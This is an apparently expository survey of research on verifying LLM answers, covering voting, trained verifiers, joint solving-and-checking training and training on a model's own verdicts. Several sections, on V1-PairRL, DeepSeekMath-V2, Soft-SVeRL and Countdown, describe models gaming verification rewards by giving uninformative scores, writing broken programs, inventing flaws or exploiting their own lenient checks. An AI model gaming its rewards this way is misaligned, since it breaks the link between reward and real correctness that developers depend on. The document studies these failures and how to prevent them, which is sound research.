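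The difference matters for a system that may decline to answer. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, its error rate on ARC-Challenge would be 12.1% when confidence came from asking the model and 14.8% when it came from the summed score. On TruthfulQA, asking would give the higher error rate, at 35.1% compared with 25.7%.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the summed score sometimes picks a different option and Phalod tested it on its own picks. The answers the models checked were also fairly poor, and Qwen2.5-7B's were correct on only 60.2% of ARC-Challenge. A check may look more useful on answers chosen this way than on answers the model has reasoned out. The results are also about deciding which questions to answer, and Bahuguna's finding shows that a signal can work for that purpose but fail to pick the best of several answers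 to one question.

### Combining a vote with a small trained verifier

A developer who has some labelled solutions can add a trained verifier to the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) provides terms for judging the result. An *override* replaces the majority's answer with another. It is a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a *regression* if it does the opposite. A method with ten rescues and eight regressions and a method with two rescues and no regressions both gain two correct answers overall, but the first gets eight problems wrong that the majority had right.

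Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions to mathematics problems, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. It reads a solution once and outputs a score without writing any reasoning. They combined the scores with the vote in two ways. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. *Pessimistic verification* takes their average score and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

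average score − α × ln N / (number of solutions with this answer + 1).

They set α to 0.5. The following invented example has six solutions with three different answers.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

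A majority vote returns 7 and best-of-N returns 9, but both combined methods return 12, which has good scores from more than one solution.

Montgomery and colleagues tested the methods on 32 solutions per problem by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
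| Best-of-N with the small verifier | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On the three mathematics sets, the verifier alone did worse than the vote, but combining the two did better than the vote alone. The gains are small, since an AIME year has 30 problems and a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. The narrow margins of error that Montgomery and colleagues report reflect repeated draws from a fixed pool of solutions. The improvement on GPQA is encouraging because the verifier had trained only on mathematics.

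Scoring the 32 solutions took about 2% as much compute as generating them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning, took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions. On AIME 2025, the combined methods beat Heimdall at equal total compute for budgets up to about the amount needed to sample 35 solutions. With larger budgets, extra samples added little, and written checks were a better use of compute.

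### Training without a reward

The term "verifier-free" has another meaning in research on training. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, use it for fine-tuning a model to imitate correct solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model, without a reward. They compare this with methods that use labels on the model's own solutions to train either the model or a verifier used to search among its samples.

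Their main result concerns a token budget H and a reward that counts the tokens remaining after a solution first reaches the correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that gets there at token 400 earns about 600, and one that needs 900 earns about 100. The proof makes two assumptions about the model before fine-tuning:

- *Heterogeneity*: its solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
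- *Anti-concentration*: it has a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average on that problem.

With n training examples, any imitation method falls short of the expert by at least order H/√n in the worst case. A simple method that learns a verifier from labels falls short by at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first bound grows as √H and the second stays constant. Imitation does worse because it must copy many different solutions, including slow ones, while labels show which of the model's own solutions are better.

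In experiments on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N with a trained verifier was about eight times as compute-efficient as imitation. But imitation did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little.

The theorem does not apply to majority voting or self-certainty, which involve neither training nor an expert to imitate. It also does not support self-verification without labels, because the verifier in the proof learns from correct labels.

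### Practice problems for a single target

Another method trains the model at test time, on problems that it writes itself. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, adapted Qwen3-8B to one programming problem at a time. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes simpler problems related to the target, each with a reference program. Running that program on test inputs produces the expected outputs. A second copy, the solver, earns a reward for each program that passes these tests. The proposer earns

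1 − 2|s − ½|,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds, so the practice problems stay at a useful level of difficulty.

One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any K numbers in the list that include it. The practice problems included counting how many numbers in the list each divisor divides, and finding the largest divisor shared by at least K of them. These steps can be combined to solve the target.

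The training never uses tests for the target problem, which is why Yoshiyama and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier. But it still runs code to check the practice problems, so it would be harder to use where no program can supply the correct outputs. It also requires a separate training run for each target problem.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the self-play method on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. With no verifier for the target, the share of correct programs among eight attempts rose by 35 percentage points. They also compared self-play with a vote that groups programs by their outputs on the target's test inputs. The vote was slightly better when the correct group was the largest. When the correct group was the second largest, the vote's accuracy fell sharply and self-play did better.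 When it ranked third or lower, only self-play produced any correct programs.

Self-play can therefore make a correct answer more common when a vote would reject it, but the model must already solve the problem in some of its attempts. The gain was close to zero on problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in at most 10% of its attempts. With a strong verifier for the target, sampling from the original model and using the verifier to select the rare correct program worked better on these problems.

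## Training one model to solve problems and to check solutions

Most of the models in the previous sections judged their own answers without being trained to do so. A developer who has problems with known answers can train a model to check solutions, and ordinary training in problem-solving already produces most of the data needed. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and an update makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. This reward labels each attempt as correct or wrong, so the developer can reuse the attempt as a checking exercise. The model reads the attempt, gives a verdict, and earns a second reward if the verdict matches the label.

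Most of the methods below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem.

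In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve MATH problems, and at the same time trained it to judge each of its own solutions by predicting "Yes" or "No". At test time, the probability of "Yes" was the solution's score, and the model wrote no reasoning before predicting. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 512 samples per problem, this joint training raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 4 points compared with a model trained only to solve problems and then prompted to judge its answers.

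### A reward for solving and a reward for checking

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, used reinforcement learning to train both solving and checking, and let the model reason before judging each solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a larger collection of mathematics problems. They drew the checking exercises only from solutions written in the previous 60 training steps, because older ones contain mistakes the model no longer makes.

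A plain reward for correct verdicts works badly once the model solves most problems. If six of eight solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how rare each kind of solution is:

- accepting a correct solution earns 2 × the share of wrong solutions to that problem;
- rejecting a wrong solution earns 2 × the share of correct ones;
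- a mistaken verdict earns nothing.

In the example, accepting a correct solution earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A verifier that always accepts or always rejects now averages 0.375, while a perfect verifier averages 0.75.

In nine of ten comparisons, the jointly trained models solved problems at least as well as the same models trained only to solve. On AIME 2024, for instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 43.0% with joint training and 37.7% without it.

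Training improved the model's checking less than its accuracy scores suggest. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions correctly 87.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the base model and 85.2% for GPT-4o. But 83.6% of its solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have been right 83.6% of the time. The published scores imply that it rejected only about 22 of some 82 wrong solutions.

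At test time, Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts to weight a vote among the samples. Each sample counts as 1 + αs votes, where s is the probability of "Yes" and α controls how much weight the verdict gets. The table compares this weighted vote with an ordinary vote and with choosing the sample that an outside reward model scored highest, using 16 samples per problem.

| Benchmark | 7B: vote | 7B: outside reward model | 7B: vote with own verdicts | 1.5B: vote | 1.5B: outside reward model | 1.5B: vote with own verdicts |
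|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 16.7% | 19.0% | 36.7% | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.3% | 64.3% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 51.0% |

The model's own verdicts improved on the vote in nine of ten comparisons, but some of the larger gains are hard to explain. For the smaller model, α was 0.1, so with 16 samples the verdicts can only break ties. An answer with seven votes scores at most 7.7 and loses to one with eight. Any smaller α should therefore select the same answers, yet Zhang and colleagues report 92.6% on MATH-500 with α = 0.03 and 93.6% with α = 0.1. That difference presumably comes from drawing new samples, so a one-point lead over the vote is weak evidence that the verdicts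 help.

### Why an outside reward model can fail

The outside reward model did worse than an ordinary vote in all ten comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the solutions it learned from and those it had to score. A reward model learns from other models' solutions, but reinforcement learning changes how a generator writes and which mistakes it still makes. The generator's own verdicts avoid this problem if the checking exercises are updated as it trains.

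To measure the mismatch, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reward model's scores and the correctness of solutions on MATH-500. It was 0.449 for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.423 for those by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.375 for those by their own trained model.

This is weak evidence, because the correlation also depends on how many solutions are correct. Suppose a reward model's scores for correct and wrong solutions differ by one standard deviation on average. The correlation is then 0.45 if half of the solutions are correct, but 0.35 if 83.6% are. Llama 3.1 8B solves about half of the MATH problems, so its higher correlation may be due only to its lower accuracy. The comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, another strong mathematics model, is probably fairer, but a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance if each model wrote one solution per problem.

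The test-time comparison is also uneven because the system combined the model's own verdicts with a vote but used the outside reward model's scores alone. A fair test would combine the outside scores with a vote too, since combining the two helped Montgomery and colleagues' small trained verifier. The mismatch may still explain some of the reward model's poor performance, but these results don't show how much.

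### Training only to solve or only to check

Training a model on both skills at once does not show which skill helps the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. Both kinds of training used the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and lasted 1,000 steps. For the checking exercises, a program labelled the model's latest solutions as correct or wrong, dropped problems that the model never solved, and chose equal numbers of each label. The model earned a reward only for correct verdicts.

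A third version alternated between the two tasks. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and then the share of correct verdicts on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check | Solving: alternating | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
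| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model used 1,152 tokens on average after training on checking, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Its average score was similar after either kind of training, but its scores on individual benchmarks could differ considerably. After training on checking, it scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500 but 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025 than after training on solving.

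One likely reason for this transfer is that a model usually has to work through a problem to judge a solution, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards sound reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested a related explanation by having GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7B model trained to check solutions recovered from these mistakes more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve problems.

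The converse claim, that learning to solve does not improve checking, has less support. It held for the 1.5B model, whether it judged its own answers or the other model's, and the 3B model got worse at checking. But training only on solving improved the 7B model as a judge by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training on checking. If this trend continues, the contrast may disappear in larger models, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

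Alternating between the tasks gave the best average for two of the three models, but its advantage over training on solving alone was only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' method, which mixes both tasks in every training step. Compared with training on solving alone, this raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 0.9 points, made no difference to the 3B model's and lowered the 7B model's by 1.7 points.

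### Two ways that joint training can collapse

When one model writes the solutions and earns rewards for judging them, it can sometimes raise its reward without improving at either task. Singh and colleagues met two such failures while developing V1-PairRL, the training counterpart of their tournament method V1-Infer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems with tests. The model wrote programs and earned 1 for each program that passed every test. It then compared two of its programs and gave each a score v between 0 and 1. The verification reward for the pair is the average over the two programs of

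1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Scores of 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for a wrong one earn 0.9. If the wrong program gets 0.4 instead, the reward drops to 0.45, because that score is too far from 0 to count.

The cutoff at 0.2 prevents the first collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a score near 0.5. Without it, a verifier that can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever scores it gives, so training doesn't push its scores away from the middle. The cutoff removes the reward for middle scores, so the verifier has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to be rewarded.

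In the second collapse, the model writes empty or obviously broken programs because they are easy to reject. It loses the reward for solving but reliably earns the reward for checking. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that writes only broken programs has no pairs to judge and earns no reward.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model's own verdicts determine its reward for solving problems, so training can raise that reward by making the model a more lenient verifier. Training on labelled examples helps keep the verdicts accurate. In V1-PairRL, the reward for a program comes from tests, so leniency can't increase it. *RL Tango* (2025) uses separate models for solving and checking and trains them in turn, so it loses the convenience of running a single model.

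To keep the comparison fair, Singh and colleagues gave both training methods eight outputs per problem. Ordinary training used all eight for programs, while joint training used four for programs and four for comparisons. The table shows how many points joint training added on three sets of programming problems.

| Joint training compared with ordinary training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
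|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Best of 16 programs, chosen by V1-Infer | +3.6 | +1.9 | +8.9 |

The gains from training are nearly the same without selection, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model writing better programs. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice in checking solutions improves solving. Singh and colleagues, however, read the second row as evidence that training improved selection.

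Singh and colleagues also compared V1-PairRL with joint training in which the model scored one program at a time. Training in pairs did better by 6.5 to 7.3 points. However, the two models used different methods to choose programs at test time, and comparing programs in pairs already helps models without any such training, so the advantage can't be credited to the training alone.

### Checking proofs that have no final answer

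A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer at all. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read whole proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from online contest archives, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.

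A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing errors that don't exist. Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and used those grades to train a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented error lowered the reward even if the score was right. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Because the first verifier was trained to raise these grades, they are not an independent measure of quality.

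The generator started as a copy of the verifier and learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. At first it was a poor judge of its own work. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × grade of the written assessment.

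The verifier scores the proof, and the generator's own score counts as accurate if it matches the verifier's. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator reports the flaw and describes it properly, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. The generator therefore earns more by reporting an error than by ignoring it, and most by fixing it. However, if the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns the full reward for missing it too, so this training can teach the generator to miss the same flaws as the verifier.

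As the generator improved, the verifier had to be trained on new proofs with subtler mistakes. Shao and colleagues eventually labelled these proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem. A proof received the lowest score given in enough confirmed analyses, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no problems. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

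For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and for the others it usually found real flaws in its own work.

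Shao and colleagues used the model's own verifier for other results, grading proofs of 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest and 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first set. However, a generator trained to score well with a verifier has an advantage when a later version of that verifier grades it. The expert-graded contests are stronger evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the self-assessment training contributed, because they don't include a version trained only on proof scores.

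### Learning to check from the reference solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaces expensive expert grades with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempt may find it when also given a correct solution. One copy of the model gets the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. A second copy gets only the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict with feedback. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the first and also rewards correct verdicts. At test time, the second copy works without the reference solution.

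Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B revise its solution each time this verifier rejected it, for up to 20 rounds. They tested this loop on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in less than 20% of 32 attempts. On the problems it had solved at least once, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On those it had never solved, accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, up to twice as high as with the untrained one. The larger Qwen3-32B, without any rounds of checking, scored 17.8% and 2.7% on the two sets.

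Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped little, which suggests that the content of the feedback matters. Wu and Raghunathan confirmed this by supplying perfect verdicts and varying only the feedback. On the easier set, feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points, and feedback from the trained one added another 3.2. They also tried a meta-verifier like that of Shao and colleagues, using GPT-5.2 because they had no access to the original, and saw little effect. This result is only weak evidence about a meta-verifier trained on expert grades.

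They then trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding it for a correct final solution. Even its first attempts became more accurate, rising from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. The same amount of additional ordinary training had no effect. Most of the gain did not require the trained verifier. Averaged over both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator trained with its own feedback, and to 31.2% when it trained with the verifier's.

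### Does learned checking transfer?

All six methods worked on problems outside their training sets, but most of those problems were of the same kind as the training problems. A verifier might also have to judge answers in another subject or from another model, and few of the experiments tested either.

| Method | Training problems | New problems of the same kind | Another subject | Other models' answers |
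|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sareen and colleagues | MATH | MATH-500, AIME 2024 and the harder MATH² | Physics questions from GPQA | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics | Five mathematics benchmarks | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics | Six mathematics benchmarks | Not tested | One related model |
| Singh and colleagues | Programming | Three sets of programming problems | Not tested | Not tested |
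| Shao and colleagues | Contest proofs | Proofs from other contests | Not tested | Graded, but accuracy not reported |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Hard mathematics | About 300 hard problems | New training on science | Only the generator used in training |

Wu and Raghunathan took the most care to keep test problems new. They used an embedding model to find and remove test problems whose text closely resembled a training problem. They also applied the whole training method to science questions. On the hardest questions in SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, accuracy rose from 1.5% without checking to 21.0%. The method therefore works in a second field, but the experiment doesn't show that a verifier trained on mathematics can check science.

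Sareen and colleagues ran the only test of that kind. After training on MATH alone, their model beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by more than 10% on GPQA physics questions, using a weighted vote over 512 samples. It also did better on MATH², whose problems each combine two skills from MATH. But joint training also improved the accuracy of single answers on these benchmarks, so some of the advantage comes from better solving. The published comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of better checking. Physics is also close to mathematics, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in law or medicine.

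The evidence on checking other models' answers comes from Chen and colleagues' judging test, where practice at checking added 5 to 17 points. The solutions being judged came from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so the test doesn't show whether the skill extends to solutions from unrelated models.

A verifier can become a poor match for its own generator as the generator continues to train. When Singh and colleagues took the checking exercises from the original model instead of the current one, the final system did worse on all three programming benchmarks. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. A verifier trained from a given round's solver made the fewest errors when checking that same solver. The labels in that test came from the solver's own attempts to finish each solution, so the test measures agreement between verifier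 and solver more than accuracy. Still, both results suggest that developers who continue to train a generator should also retrain its verifier.

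## Training on the model's own verdicts without correct answers

Most of the training methods described so far needed known answers, program tests or expert grades. *Closed-loop training* instead rewards a model's attempts at problems based on its own votes, confidence or verdicts. If this worked as well as training with correct answers, developers could improve a model on any problems they could collect, including unsolved ones. But a wrong answer that the model favours can earn the same reward as a correct one.

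### Rewarding the most common answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a simple version of this training. The model attempts a problem several times, and an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Each training step then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the current model.

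The KL divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the price of changing them. The solution multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Attempts that end in the most common answer therefore gain a factor of α = exp(1/β), while the others keep a factor of 1. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

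αp / (αp + 1 − p).

This is the same as multiplying its odds, p/(1 − p), by α. Suppose α is 2 and the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time. Over three steps, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, 8:3 and then 16:3, so the probability rises from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if the answer is wrong, the same three steps cut the combined probability of all other answers, including the correct one, from 60% to 16%.

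This effect is known as *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on the answers the model already prefers. A real training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. He et al. prove that the probability of the most common answer still approaches 100%, provided that the same answer stays the most common and every step covers at least a fixed share of the distance. They tested this on four MATH-500 problems, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer to each problem began with 7–15% of the attempts, kept its lead throughout, and reached 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

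A fully sharpened model gives in one attempt the answer that a majority vote would have returned before training. In theory, this training therefore saves the computation needed for voting but cannot make the model more accurate than the vote.

In the theory, the penalty at each step measures change from the latest model. If it measured change from the original model instead, the 40% answer in the example would stop rising at 57%. He and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the model's collapse by only about 40 steps. Such a short delay is expected, because α is then exp(200), and a penalty that weak hardly limits sharpening.

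### Early gains and later collapse

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight attempts per problem. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier American contest. At first, rewarding the most common answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, and sometimes better. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell.

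They then tried five kinds of self-generated reward and varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts. Performance eventually fell in nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The model collapsed sooner when each vote used more attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it did so within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole first pass.

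Sharpening alone cannot explain a complete collapse, because a model that settled on its original most common answer to each problem would still be right wherever that answer was right. He et al. place the collapse at the training step where the reward matches true correctness for fewer than 1% of attempts. At that point, nearly all attempts at each problem give the same wrong answer, so the model now fails even the problems it used to get right.

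The theorem applies to one problem at a time, but a real model uses the same parameters for thousands of problems. The model could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and long training may lead it towards such a shortcut. If it does, the theorem's assumption that each problem keeps its most common answer no longer holds.

Rewards based on confidence had the same weaknesses in training as in choosing among samples. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, and rewarding average confidence over the tokens led to repetition. Only self-certainty declined as slowly as the majority reward.

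The time of collapse also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on the output of a strong reasoning model, did not collapse during the run, and its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate. Larger models were not more stable, as Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version.

He and colleagues suggest using the time at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with true correctness, so a developer would need some correct answers or another sign of collapse.

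### Small sets of problems

Collapse can be avoided by training on a small set of problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

They attribute this to how much training changes the model. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its probabilities had changed about half as much as after 600 steps on 512. There may also be a simpler reason. The training algorithm, GRPO, gets no signal from a problem once all the attempts at it earn the same reward. With 32 problems, the model's attempts soon agree on every one, and training practically stops. This takes longer with a large set, so the model has more time to learn a shortcut.

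A developer could therefore train a model briefly on just the problems that need answers. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up. It also improved on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training.

In another test, they trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers. Afterwards, the 7B model was right in 68.1% of single attempts, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 attempts before training. The 1.5B model reached 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for the vote. Both results exceed the theoretical ceiling, so on some problems the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because practice on one problem helped with others.

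The size of this benefit is uncertain. The documentation for the training method, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), also reports that training consistently raises accuracy above that of the original model's vote. But it lists three runs of an early version that solved only 13, 13 and 14 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43–47%). These runs probably used the 7B model, in which case they scored below its voting accuracy.

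### How wrong answers can teach something useful

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using the average log-likelihood of an attempt as the reward. They then compared the model's *greedy* answers (those given at temperature 0) before and after training. Two changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more certain of what it already did.

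In the two problems that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. This is possible because greedy generation picks the most probable token at each point, which doesn't always produce the most probable solution. Suppose the two steps of one solution have probabilities of 60% and 50%, and those of another have 40% and 90%. Greedy generation takes the 60% step, but the second solution is more probable overall (36% compared with 30%). Training that rewards whole solutions makes the second one more likely, until greedy generation produces it too.

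He and colleagues next chose six problems on which the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each separately. These runs reinforced wrong answers, but the greedy answers to two problems not used in training changed from wrong to right.

The likely explanation is that training on any problem changes parameters the model uses for all problems. The model learned to favour whatever it found most probable overall, which for the two test problems happened to be the correct solution. But He and colleagues had picked two problems that direct training had already corrected. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening on wrong answers can help on other problems, but not how often it does.

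A less selective test gave a similar result. He et al. collected 32 problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of its attempts. After the first 100 steps of training with the majority reward, every answer that earned a reward was wrong. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with reasoning. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the early gains to the base model learning the expected output format. A higher benchmark score after closed-loop training is therefore weak evidence that the model's labels were correct.

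### Rewards from explicit verdicts

A vote or a confidence score only shows which answer the model prefers. A separate check could in principle reward a rare correct answer over a common wrong one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one.

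They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote an expression, then judged it in response to a second prompt, and the verdict was the reward. Both models became more accurate this way than with the average log-likelihood as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model exploiting weaknesses in its own checking. The verdicts then improved again and stayed more than 50% accurate, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

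The 1.7B base model learned with only the longer of two checking prompts. The shorter prompt listed four conditions to check. The longer one added instructions to reject anything that was not a valid expression and not to look for a new solution. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, which is better at following instructions, learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from over 60% to over 80%.

This may not have been closed-loop training, because the paper's description of how rewards were computed mentions a public scoring program. Oumi (2025), which makes open training software, publishes a slightly modified copy of this program. The copy checks that the expression uses each number exactly once and compares its value with the target. If the rewards came from this program, the model was training with correct labels.

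The results suggest that He and colleagues did not use the scoring program as the reward when training on self-verification. They tracked the self-verification reward separately from the true reward, and the two often disagreed. If the program had supplied the reward, the two would always have matched, and the wording of the verification prompt would have made no difference. They probably used the program as the reward only in a comparison run with correct labels, and otherwise only to monitor accuracy. Because the paper's description is ambiguous, the Countdown result is weaker evidence than the experiments with the majority reward.

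When a model judges itself, training changes its verdicts as well as its answers, as the drop at step 200 shows. He and colleagues nonetheless group self-verification with compilers and proof checkers, which stay equally reliable however much the model changes. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check.

### From small logic puzzles to larger ones

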